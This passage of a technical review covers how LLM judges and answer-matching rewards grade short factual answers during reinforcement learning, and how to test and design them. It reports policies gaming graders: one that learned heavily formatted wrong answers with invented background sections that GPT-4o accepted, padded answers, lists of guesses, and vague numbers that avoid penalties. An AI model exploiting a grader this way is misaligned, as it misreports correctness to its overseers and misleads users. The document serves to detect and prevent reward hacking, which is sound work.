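With 50 pairs, chance can move such a score by up to 0.28 either way, so the two negative values in the length column are compatible with no bias. All five judges chose the complete answer over the cut-off one at least 88 per cent of the time. To see whether formatting made the answers easier to read, two people judged 30 of the layout pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The paper has a single independent author, and its scores contradict a passage in it that says all five judges preferred concise answers.

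*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a much larger study, tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. This does not rule out length bias. The pairs were ordinary answers that differed in quality as well as length, so the study did not measure what happens when someone pads a given answer. A judge could also penalize length in one kind of question, reward it in another and still show a correlation near zero.

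The same study shows that a grader can make the same error consistently, so repeating a test is a poor substitute for a control. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time they judged the same pairs, yet both favoured answers because of their position.

### A policy that learned to format its wrong answers

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes how this weakness appeared in a real training run, one of 16 that compared four mixtures of rewards on four base models. The runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In this run, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference, following the long marking instructions that OpenAI wrote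 for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Su's team kept SimpleQA out of training and used it to measure progress, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

The run looked normal for about 400 steps. Then the share of SimpleQA answers judged correct rose from about 5 to about 95 per cent within a few hundred steps. None of the other 15 runs had a similar rise.

The team took a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions and checked whether each answer contained the reference answer or its significant words. The judge passed 47 of the trained policy's answers (31.3 per cent), but only 10 answers (6.7 per cent) matched the reference, and 40 of the 47 that passed did not. Before training, the judge had passed 5.3 per cent of answers and 8.0 per cent had matched, so the policy had not become better at the questions. The gap also appeared on HotpotQA, where the judge passed 50.7 per cent and 16.0 per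 cent matched. The post does not explain why the training curve reached about 95 per cent when the judge passed only 31.3 per cent of the fixed sample.

The answers had changed in appearance. They were longer and full of headings, bullets and bold type. On HotpotQA, 59 per cent had headings, compared with at most 22 per cent in any other run, and 55 per cent had an invented background section, compared with at most 13 per cent.

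Su's team first checked whether the judge's verdicts were due to chance. They had GPT-4o judge the same SimpleQA answers five more times. The pass rate stayed between 32 and 34 per cent, and at least 95 per cent of the answers got the same verdict in all five rounds. This rules out random error in the judging but doesn't show what caused the verdicts.

To find out, they had GPT-4o add headings, bullets and structure to the answers without changing the content, then judged them again. They repeated the test with a second reformatting model, which the post labels "GPT-5 (o3)".

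| Answers from | Test set | As written | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

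Reformatting answers with GPT-4o tripled the untrained model's pass rate on SimpleQA. The post argues that the exploiting policy gained little from reformatting because it had already converged on the style the judge scored highest. Three of the policy's four results fit that explanation, but on SimpleQA it gained ten points, almost as much as the other models.

The reformatting test has a more serious weakness. Both reformatting models know far more facts than Qwen3-4B, and either may have corrected an answer or added the right name while reformatting it. The post doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference, a count that would have easily settled whether this happened. The original check is also crude, because it misses correct answers worded differently from the reference and would count an answer that mentions the right person only to reject them.

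The team then replaced the judge prompt with five lines asking whether the answer means the same as the reference. They have not seen the problem since, in what the post calls "many more" configurations. This is weak evidence that the shorter prompt works, because they also changed the sampling settings and the exploit had appeared in only one of 16 runs. If the old judge failed at that rate, there would be a 52 per cent chance of seeing no exploit in ten more runs with it.

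Even so, this case exposes a failure that tests on ready-made answers can miss. GPT-4o was the judge least swayed by formatting in Soumik's comparisons, yet here it passed dozens of well-formatted wrong answers. Soumik's test had it compare two answers, while here it checked one answer against a reference. The exploiting policy also invented background that Soumik's pairs did not contain. A builder should therefore test the judge on the exact task it will perform in training, and include answers from policies that have already trained against it.

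### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

Testing a grader alone shows which answers it would accept, but not which answers the policy will produce in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small judge of mathematical answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. The policy began to exploit the fine-tuned judge after about 450 training steps. In their experiment, the policy never exploited the original judge, even though that judge wrongly accepted at least four kinds of worthless answer more than 20 per cent of the time.

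Lyu and colleagues, whose product rule correctly named the first exploited flaw in all 12 main runs with exploitation, explain the difference by counting rewards. They call the quantity exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, p is the share of those answers that follow a given pattern, and f is the share of answers following the pattern that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is therefore the number of times per step that training rewards the pattern at the start of a run. With N = 256, a pattern that appears in 0.5 per cent of answers and is wrongly accepted 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 1.15. A second pattern that appears in 2 per cent of answers and is wrongly accepted 40 per cent of the time has an exposure of 2.05, so the rule predicts that the policy will exploit the second pattern first.

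The frequency p alone correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in only two of the 12 runs. In six further runs, the researchers introduced only two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one would be exploited first and either f or p predicted the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 led to exploitation in the main 300-step runs. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 runs on hard problems whose top pattern reached that level, and in none of the eight whose top pattern was below it. It also started earlier when exposure was higher. The fitted curve predicts that exploitation starts at about step 144 for an exposure of 1.92 and step 68 for an exposure of 4, though in the six further runs it started roughly a third sooner than predicted.

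GRPO reinforces an answer only if it scores above its group's average, so a pattern such as listing answers gains nothing, however common it is, if the judge accepts it less often than the policy's ordinary answers. This probably explains the rule's one wrong prediction in four runs where a program rejected one pattern outright. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 per cent of the time, barely more than the 26 per cent for all answers, and a different pattern won. In two of the four runs, the program rejected the pattern that had originally won, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one and 20 in the other before the policy found a different pattern.

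Exposure predicts only which pattern takes over first. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily replaced it later. All the evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, math problems with integer answers, and 14 patterns the researchers already knew about. The rule has not been tested on padding or lists of guesses, although both quantities are easy to measure in those cases.

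### A worked test plan

Take a planned run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step, in which a judge compares short factual answers with a reference.

1. Write down the correct verdict for every kind of altered answer, and the results that will stop the run, before grading anything.
2. Draw 400 questions from the training set, mostly hard ones, and get one right and one wrong answer to each. Have a person confirm which is which.
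3. Make the four changes to every answer, with their controls. Read 50 rewrites of each kind and discard any change that fails often.
4. Grade everything with the prompt, settings and answer-extraction step that the training run will use.
5. Sample 4,000 answers from the starting policy, 16 to each of 250 questions, as Lyu and colleagues did. Count the padded answers and lists of guesses, grade them, and calculate the exposure of each pattern.

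A sample of 400 questions gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way on a rate near 50 per cent, and about 3 on a rate near 10 per cent. With 150 questions, the margin on a rate near 50 per cent is 8 points. If the judge makes no mistakes on 400 altered answers, its true error rate could still be 0.75 per cent.

Comparing the same answers before and after a change is more precise, because only the changed verdicts count. If b rejections become acceptances and c acceptances become rejections among n answers, then:

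net gain = (b − c) / n
margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose adding headings and bullets to 400 wrong answers makes the grader accept 36 that it had rejected and reject 12 that it had accepted. Its acceptance rate for these answers rises by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the true increase is probably between 2.7 and 9.3 points. The calculation should use one answer per question because answers to the same question tend to share errors.

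A sensible first limit is that no change may produce a net gain on wrong answers if the whole interval for that gain is above zero. Headings and bullets fail this test in the example. The limit is strict because training selects for any change that raises the score. Even so, a sample of this size can easily miss a true gain of 2 or 3 points.

The second limit is on exposure. Suppose 3 per cent of the policy's answers list several guesses without choosing one, and the judge accepts 45 per cent of these answers, which the builder wants rejected. The exposure is 256 × 0.03 × 0.45, or 3.5. Exploitation began at 1.92 in Lyu's runs, so the run should not start. If a new prompt cuts acceptance to 2 per cent, exposure falls to 0.15. Ordinary answers pass more than 2 per cent of the time, so training would now discourage the lists.

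Longer runs need a stricter limit. In the main experiments, a pattern took hold after training had rewarded it between 234 and 804 times, so a cautious builder could multiply exposure by the planned number of steps and postpone the run if the product exceeds 200. For the repaired judge, the product is 46 over 300 steps but 307 over 2,000. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples may still make up 0.075 per cent of answers. That is an exposure of up to 0.19, or about 380 over 2,000 steps, so a run of that length would need a larger sample to rule out a product above 200. This limit is extrapolated from one small policy, and builders should replace it as they gather their own records.

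The last limit applies during training. Every 100 steps, the builder grades the policy's answers to a fixed set of questions outside the training data and counts those that pass without containing the reference answer. In Su's sample, that count rose from 1 of 150 before training to 40 of 150 at the end, an increase of 26 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7. If the increase exceeds its margin of error, the builder should pause the run until someone has read the answers, since some may be correct but worded differently from the reference.

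## Deciding which short answers to accept

Testing a grader requires first deciding which answers should pass. For short factual questions, that decision is an acceptance rule, and the rules in use range from very strict to very loose.

### Four rules, from strict to loose

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. A same-meaning rule accepts any wording that states what the reference states and nothing else. A containment rule with a ban on contradictions also allows additions, as long as the answer includes the reference and nothing in it conflicts with the reference. An any-match rule gives full credit if any item in the answer is right. The table applies all four to the question about the hottest planet, with "Venus" as the reference.

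| Answer | Exact match | Same meaning | Contained, no contradiction | Any-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Venus" | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| "The second planet from the Sun" | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| "Venus, which has no moons" | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| "Mercury, Venus or Jupiter" | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |

Only the any-match rule accepts the shotgun answer. Forbidding contradictions is enough to stop it, but a simple program cannot enforce that ban. A program can check whether the string "Venus" occurs in the answer, a test called containment or cover exact match. This test accepts both the shotgun answer and "any planet except Venus", and it rejects the correct answer "the second planet from the Sun". A builder who uses only this test is in practice applying an any-match rule, even if they meant to forbid contradictions.

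### What an extra guess is worth

Suppose an any-match grader accepts each guess with probability a, independently of the others. All n guesses fail with probability (1 − a)^n, so:

P(at least one guess accepted) = 1 − (1 − a)^n

At a = 0.05, a single guess succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten guesses succeeds 40 per cent of the time. At a = 0.20, these figures rise to 20 and 89 per cent.

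Open questions raise a, the chance that a plausible guess is accepted. That chance may be 1 in 20 for the year of an obscure treaty, where only one answer is right, but 1 in 5 for a gene linked to some disease, where many answers may be right. Listing ten guesses instead of one raises the chance of passing by 35 percentage points on the treaty question and 69 on the gene question. With ten guesses, the gain is largest when a is about 0.23, and it shrinks beyond that because a single guess already passes so often.

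The same formula applies to the grader's own mistakes. If the grader checks each item separately and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of wrong items, it will pass a list of 20 wrong items about 33 per cent of the time.

Real guesses are rarely independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate the chance of a match. When only one answer can be right, the chances add up. A policy that gives Venus a 50 per cent chance, Mercury 30 and Jupiter 10 has a 90 per cent chance of a match if it names all three, but the formula would give 69. But ten rewordings of one idea tend to pass or fail together, so listing all ten may earn no more reward than listing one.

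The success rate also depends on how a varies between questions. Suppose a is 0.40 for half the questions and zero for the other half. The average is 0.20, but ten guesses succeed on only 50 per cent of questions, compared with 89 per cent if a were 0.20 for every question. A builder can avoid these assumptions by having the grader mark real lists of one, three and ten guesses from the starting policy.

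### How the SimpleQA prompt treats hedges and lists

The long marking instructions that GPT-4o followed in Su's training run come from SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer. The instructions use three grades. An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged. It counts as not attempted if it leaves out some of the reference but does not contradict it.

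Most of the prompt consists of examples. These are some of its verdicts on answers that name Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha:

| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Both names, with a remark that the speaker is not sure | Correct |
| Both names, with dates of birth | Correct |
| Both names and "Susan" | Incorrect |
| Either the right pair or one of two wrong pairs | Incorrect |
| "Malia" and nothing else | Incorrect |
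| Malia, with an admission of not knowing the other name | Not attempted |

Hedging therefore does not change the grade of a complete answer that names nobody else, and a wrong name is still wrong when hedged. An answer with several incompatible guesses is incorrect even if one of them is right. In the paper's second example, the question is which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match, and an answer that gives the right name but then tentatively mentions a team-mate is incorrect.

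The prompt is less clear about extra facts. It allows a hedged answer to pass only if it contains no incorrect information, but it defines an incorrect answer as one that conflicts with the reference. An answer that gives the right name but adds a false statement about something else doesn't clearly fit either rule. The judge is also given only the reference, so it has to rely on its own knowledge to spot the false statement. An answer that makes many claims can therefore pass even if some are false. The shorter prompt in *Cortex* (2026) removes the ambiguity by marking any answer that adds a false claim as incorrect, but its judge has no extra information for checking the claim.

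A policy can also avoid being marked wrong by giving vague numbers. If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is graded as incorrect, but "around 100k" is graded as not attempted. If wrong answers are penalized more than unattempted ones, the policy could learn to add "around" to its numbers.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on only two. Those answers did not come from a policy trained against the judge, so this result is consistent with the failure in Su's run.

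The prompt is still in use. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reproduces much of it, and *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) adapts it to questions with several reference answers. Other prompts use the same three grades but set a different threshold for accepting an answer. The one in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts an answer that "matches, implies or covers" the reference, and "Mercury, Venus or Jupiter" arguably covers "Venus". Even when a grader's grades are described as "SimpleQA-style", a builder needs to read its prompt to know which answers it accepts.

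### Training with the rule as the reward

Some of the best evidence on acceptance rules comes from search agents, which are language models that look up documents before answering. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require several facts, and varied only the reward for the final answer. Exact match and containment each paid 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The third reward was word overlap, or F1:

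F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The table shows the percentage of test answers that contained the reference.

| Training reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Containment | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Word overlap | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The model trained with word overlap as its reward did slightly better on the containment test than the model trained on containment itself. The containment-trained model often gave long answers that included the right one among extraneous material. On HotpotQA, 65.0 per cent of its answers contained the reference but only 53.4 per cent matched it exactly, compared with 65.4 and 58.0 per cent for the model trained on word overlap. The difference was much smaller on the other two test sets.

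Total response length would not have exposed this, because responses were longest under word overlap. The total probably includes the reasoning and searches before the final answer, so a builder should measure the final answer's length separately.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report the same behaviour in *ZeroSearch*. In preliminary experiments, their policy often wrote excessively long answers, which raised the chance of including the right one. They call the reward "exact match", but a strict exact match would give such answers no reward, so their check presumably accepted any answer that contained the right one. They switched to a reward based on word overlap and give no figures for the change.

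Scoring by word overlap reduces the gain from listing answers but doesn't eliminate it. If the reference is "Venus", then under F1 "Venus" scores 1 and "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter" scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 1), or 0.5. Suppose a policy assigns equal probability to N one-word answers, one of which is right. A single guess has an expected score of 1/N. A list of n of them contains the right one with probability n/N and then scores 2/(n + 1), so its expected score is 2n/(n + 1) times that of a single guess. Listing two answers raises the expected score by a third, listing three raises it by half, and a very long list almost doubles it. Naming one answer scores better only when the policy gives that answer a clearly higher probability than the others. F1 also gives partial credit to some wrong answers. If the reference is "20 June 1837", for example, "20 June 1838" scores 0.67.

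Exact match removes the reward for lists but can leave a weak policy with too little to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters using three random seeds for each of three rewards: exact match, word overlap, and word overlap plus a small reward for correct format. Based on the best results from the first 180 steps, the model trained with exact match scored lowest with every seed, even when it was evaluated by exact match.

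One likely reason is that GRPO, which they also used, teaches the model nothing when all its answers to a question score the same. The model wrote five answers per question, and if each has a 9 per cent chance of matching exactly, all five fail 62 per cent of the time. Partial credit scores a near miss higher than nonsense, so the model can still learn from some of those questions.

The result may not hold for larger models. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of models with at least 3 billion parameters in which plain word overlap did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving final answers. They also note that the comparison in *R1-Searcher* used a single seed.

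A builder can also apply containment to the evidence an agent collects instead of to its answer. *SIGHT* (2026) scores the answer by word overlap and adds 0.2 if the collected evidence contains the reference answer. The small bonus limits what an agent can gain by collecting everything it finds. But on a hard question where every answer scores zero, the bonus may be the only reward the agent can get.

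### When many answers are right

A single reference answer is not enough to grade responses to a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model can grade them without a reference, but it may arbitrarily score some right answers higher than others. If it scores "red" far above "indigo", it will train the policy to answer "red" every time.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 102 hand-made questions in a category called Ties. The score combines two conditions. The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives the right answers red, green and indigo 2.0, 1.6 and 0.9, and the wrong answers brown and pink 0.7 and 0.2. It meets the first condition, since 0.9 is above 0.7.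 It fails the second, because that gap is only 0.2 while the right answers differ by up to 1.1. Training on these scores would push the policy harder from "indigo" to "red" than from "brown" to "indigo".

Of the 21 graders with the best overall results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest on Ties, with 67.2 out of 100, and an LLM judge based on a 70-billion-parameter model scored highest, with 90.6. The overall leader, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored 81.2. Training data sometimes made a large difference. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the best scored 62.4 when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 on another, and 87.6 on both.

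A good Ties score is weak evidence that a reward model handles shotgun answers well. The examples in the RewardBench 2 paper are single answers such as "red" and "green", so a model could rank all of them properly and still overrate "red, brown or pink". A builder can add such lists to the test and require each to score below any single right answer. Ties scores also correlated only weakly with results in best-of-16 selection, which the researchers attribute to the lack of similar questions in those tests. Some published RewardBench 2 results omit Ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves it out because the category did not fit its set-up.

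### What strictness costs

Strict rules reject right answers that are worded unexpectedly. Huang and colleagues tested three programs that check mathematical answers against a reference. More than 99 per cent of the answers the programs accepted were right, but they rejected about 14 per cent of right answers on average. Typical errors were failing to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or an angle in radians with the same angle in degrees. The programs rejected about 22 per cent of right answers on the hardest of the four mathematics datasets, and over 40 per cent on general science questions. They also made more of these errors on answers from stronger models.

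Huang's team added a small LLM judge that checked only the answers the program had rejected. With the judge, the trained policy's average on mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3 per cent. A policy can learn some of the expected wording during training, but longer training with the program alone did not close the gap.

In this two-stage design, the program rejects every answer that lists several guesses and passes it to the judge, so only the judge's instruction about multiple guesses can prevent it from being accepted. The type of judge matters too. The fine-tuned judge that Huang's policy exploited wrote out its reasoning before deciding. Another judge, which gave only a verdict, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout one training run, but that run was on mathematics, where answers rarely contain several guesses.

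Strict grading can also discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, the model loses nothing by guessing. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38.2 per cent of questions correctly and 60.8 per cent incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 per cent correctly and 36.1 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer most of the rest. A pass-or-fail reward would place GPT-4o more than nine points ahead despite its many additional errors, which is a reason to keep separate grades for correct, incorrect and declined answers, and to penalise incorrect ones.

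Even the three-grade system penalizes one kind of honest answer. "Probably Venus, though it could be Mercury" is more informative than a bare "Venus" from an equally unsure policy, yet a grader using the SimpleQA prompt marks it incorrect. The simplest fix is to ask for confidence separately. To measure how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, Wei and colleagues asked for one best guess and a percentage in two labelled fields. This format lets the policy express doubt without giving a second answer.

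### Writing the rule

A sensible default for short factual answers is to accept any wording of the right answer but reject responses that give more than one answer. The following procedure does this.

1. Sort the questions into those with one right answer, those where any of several answers will do, and those that ask for a set. Each group needs its own rule.
2. Narrow the ambiguous questions. The SimpleQA writers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". Even so, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of their questions are faulty, some because they have two right answers.
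3. List the accepted names, units and degree of precision for each reference. "1837" may or may not be enough when the reference is "20 June 1837".
4. Require a separate field for the final answer and grade only that field. A policy can then weigh up several candidates in its reasoning without penalty.
5. Decide what happens to several guesses, and write it into the prompt.

When a response gives several guesses to a question with one right answer, the grader can reasonably either grade only the first guess or reject the whole list. If it grades only the first, the list gets the same reward as that guess would alone, so training neither encourages nor discourages lists. Rejecting the whole list encourages the policy to commit to one answer. This is better for users, who would otherwise still have to read the list.

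When a question has several acceptable answers, the grader can require every item in a list to be correct. If each guess is independently correct with probability a, a list of n guesses passes with probability a^n. At a = 0.20, three guesses pass 0.8 per cent of the time and a single guess passes 20 per cent of the time, so a policy that is guessing does far better by giving one answer.

For questions with one right answer, the instruction to an LLM judge could read:

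> Grade only the final-answer field. Mark it correct if it commits to one answer that means the same as a reference answer. Ignore differences in wording, spelling, layout and equivalent units. If it offers two or more answers that cannot all be true, mark it incorrect, even if one is right or the others are hedged. Do not count alternatives that it mentions only to reject. If it gives no answer, or one too vague to check, mark it not attempted.

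Before training, a person should read 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers from the starting policy. If many of the rejected answers are right, the fix is to add aliases or loosen the definition of "same meaning", not to loosen the rule on multiple guesses. Someone has to keep reading answers during training because, as Moya and colleagues proved, the grader's verdicts alone cannot show which accepted answers are wrong.

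## Choosing a scoring rule and a cap for lists of short answers

Rejecting every list makes sense when a question has one right answer and the user wants only that. But a doctor or an archivist may prefer a few good candidates to one uncertain guess. The grader then has to give lists some credit without making longer lists always score higher. A builder can use a scoring rule that penalizes extra guesses, or set a fixed cap on the number of guesses.

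One example is enough to compare the options. Suppose the question is which city an obscure treaty was signed in. The policy gives Vienna a 40 per cent chance, Paris 25, Berlin 15 and Rome 10, with the remaining 10 spread across other cities. Only one city can be right, and the policy lists its best guesses first.

### Four rules applied to one question

The chance C that a list contains the right city is the sum of the listed probabilities, so it is 0.40, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90 for lists of one to four cities. The expected score of a list of n cities under each rule follows from C:

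- **Any-match** gives 1 point if the right city is anywhere in the list, so the expected score is C.
- **Divided credit** gives 1/n points if the right city is in the list, so the expected score is C/n.
- **F1** here counts whole guesses instead of words, so a list with the right city earns 2/(n + 1) points. The expected score is 2C/(n + 1).
- **A charge per wrong guess** gives 1 point for the right city and subtracts λ for each wrong one. A list contains n − C wrong cities on average, so the expected score is C − λ(n − C).

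| Cities listed | Any-match | Divided credit | F1 | Charge of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.325 | **0.433** | **0.313** |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.267 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | **0.90** | 0.225 | 0.36 | 0.125 |

Each additional city raises the score under any-match. Divided credit favours a single guess, while F1 and the charge favour two guesses. Training reinforces whichever list length scores higher on average, so the policy doesn't need to calculate these scores.

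### When one more guess pays

The same formulas give the probability p a further guess must have to raise the expected score. Suppose the list already has n guesses with a combined probability of C.

Under divided credit, adding a guess raises the expected score only if (C + p)/(n + 1) > C/n, which simplifies to p > C/n. The new guess must therefore be more likely to be correct than the average guess already listed. This never happens when a policy lists its best guesses first, so a single guess is always at least as good as a list.

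Adding an answer raises the expected F1 score only if 2(C + p)/(n + 2) exceeds 2C/(n + 1), which simplifies to p > C/(n + 1). Adding Paris raises the score because its probability of 0.25 is above the threshold of 0.40/2, or 0.20. The threshold for Berlin is then 0.65/3, or about 0.217, so adding it at 0.15 lowers the score.

With a charge, the new guess earns 1 point with probability p and loses λ otherwise. It pays if p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or

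p > λ / (1 + λ)

At λ = 0.25 the threshold is 0.20, so Paris passes and Berlin fails. The same threshold applies to every guess, whatever else is in the list. It also applies when a question has several right answers, because each guess adds its own expected gain or loss to the total.

F1 and the charge agree in this example but can differ widely when a policy is very uncertain. Suppose it gives each of 20 cities a 5 per cent chance of being correct. Listing all 20 then maximises expected F1, as it would for any set of equally likely answers. Under a charge of 0.25, each city listed loses 0.19 points on average, so the best response is to name none. The results differ because the value of a guess under F1 depends on the other guesses in the list, whereas under the charge a guess is worth including only if its probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

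*Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) analyses scoring rules that give a list of s guesses g(s) points if it contains the right answer and nothing otherwise. Any-match, divided credit and F1 are all rules of this type. The paper proves that the best list always consists of the most likely candidates, so you only need to find its length. For these three rules and many others, you can find it by adding guesses from most to least likely and stopping as soon as one more would lower the expected score.

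Mortier and colleagues also object to divided credit. If ten diagnoses each have a 10 per cent chance of being right, listing all ten always earns 0.1 points, and naming one earns a full point a tenth of the time. The expected scores are equal, but a doctor would rather have the list. They therefore recommend rules that give a list of s guesses more than 1/s when it contains the right answer.

The F-beta score, a generalization of F1, meets this condition and lets the builder adjust list length. A list of s answers that contains the right one scores (1 + β²)/(β² + s), and adding another guess raises the expected score if p > C/(n + β²). Setting β to 1 gives F1. With β = 2, the expected scores for listing one to four cities in the treaty example are 0.40, 0.542, 0.571 and 0.563, so listing three is best.

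### Setting the charge

The charge can be based on what a guess is worth to the user. If the user gains V from finding the right answer and loses c by checking a wrong one, then λ = c/V. An archivist willing to check up to four wrong cities to find the right one has a λ of 0.25. For a doctor, finding the right diagnosis may be worth 20 unnecessary checks. λ is then 0.05 and the threshold is 4.8 per cent, so all four candidates in the example would be worth listing.

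*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same kind of penalty for single answers, set by a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering has a higher expected score than declining if p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t. This is the condition above with λ = t/(1 − t), so a penalty of 0.25 corresponds to a threshold of 0.20. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and 0.9 requires 9. For 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

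Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Some university entrance exams in India do penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

Kalai's team proposes stating the threshold in each question's instructions. They accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm of a mistake, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and the user. With an explicit threshold, the same model can answer freely at 0.2 and cautiously at 0.9, and a tester can check whether its error rate changes accordingly. A builder could vary the stated threshold during training to teach the model to adjust its caution, though the paper proposes stated thresholds for evaluation.

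A penalty changes behaviour only if the policy can avoid it. If the only possible rewards are 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, responses rank the same as they would with 1 and 0. The grader must therefore give "I don't know" its own score or subtract points for each wrong guess in a list.

The penalty for a rejected guess, λ, must also be large enough to offset the grader's errors. Suppose an LLM judge assesses each guess separately and accepts a share f of wrong ones. A wrong guess then earns f − λ(1 − f) on average, which is positive if f exceeds the same threshold, λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 0.25, adding wrong guesses raises the expected score only if the judge accepts more than 20 per cent of them. With the doctor's penalty of 0.05, the threshold is 4.8 per cent.

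### What length penalties did in training

In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained medical models to give ranked lists of answers, using either any-match or reciprocal rank as the reward. Reciprocal rank gives 1 point if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. In the treaty example, lists of one to four cities would earn an expected 0.40, 0.525, 0.575 and 0.60 under reciprocal rank. Extra guesses earn less than under any-match, but they never lower the score.

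Four of the starting models ended up writing lists that averaged more than 700 items. The researchers suggest that these models repeated items at the end and became less likely to stop, so some of the extra length probably did not come from searching for more matches. A fifth model, AlphaMed, had already been trained with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, and its lists averaged fewer than five items.

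The researchers then multiplied the any-match reward by 1 − a(L − 1), where L is the list length and a is 0.3, and never let the factor fall below zero. A right answer in a list of two earned 0.7 points, and one in a list of four earned 0.1. They applied the penalty to AlphaMed and three of the models that gave very long lists. An LLM judge graded the test answers.

| Starting model | Average list length | Right answer anywhere in list | Reciprocal-rank score |
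|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 808 → 1.3 | 59.8% → 26.7% | 34.7 → 25.1 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 829 → 1.4 | 57.0% → 26.9% | 31.9 → 25.0 |
| m1 7B | 772 → 1.2 | 66.3% → 33.2% | 37.1 → 32.2 |
| AlphaMed 7B | 4.8 → 1.3 | 57.3% → 33.6% | 44.2 → 31.9 |

The fall in the middle column overstates the loss for the first three models, since nobody would read 800 diagnoses. The loss for AlphaMed is real, because a doctor could easily have checked its original five-item lists, which contained the right answer far more often than the short ones.

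The penalty was too strong for a task that called for lists. In a further test with Qwen2.5 7B and reciprocal rank, lists averaged 4.7 items without a penalty, 1.5 with a = 0.1 and 1.2 with a = 0.3. The treaty example gives a similar result, since listing two cities is best at 0.1 and listing one is best at 0.3. All four cities are worth listing under this reward only if a is below about 0.04. The researchers say they chose 0.3 arbitrarily, but a builder can do this calculation before training.

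A gentler kind of penalty applies only when a list is longer than the reference. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions that people show in videos. The metric they used as a reward ignored synonyms, so extra emotion words cost nothing and might match the reference. The model learned to write long lists of them. The researchers tried three factors for lists longer than the reference, where n is the number of words given and m the number in the reference:

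| Factor | Value for n = 6, m = 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 |
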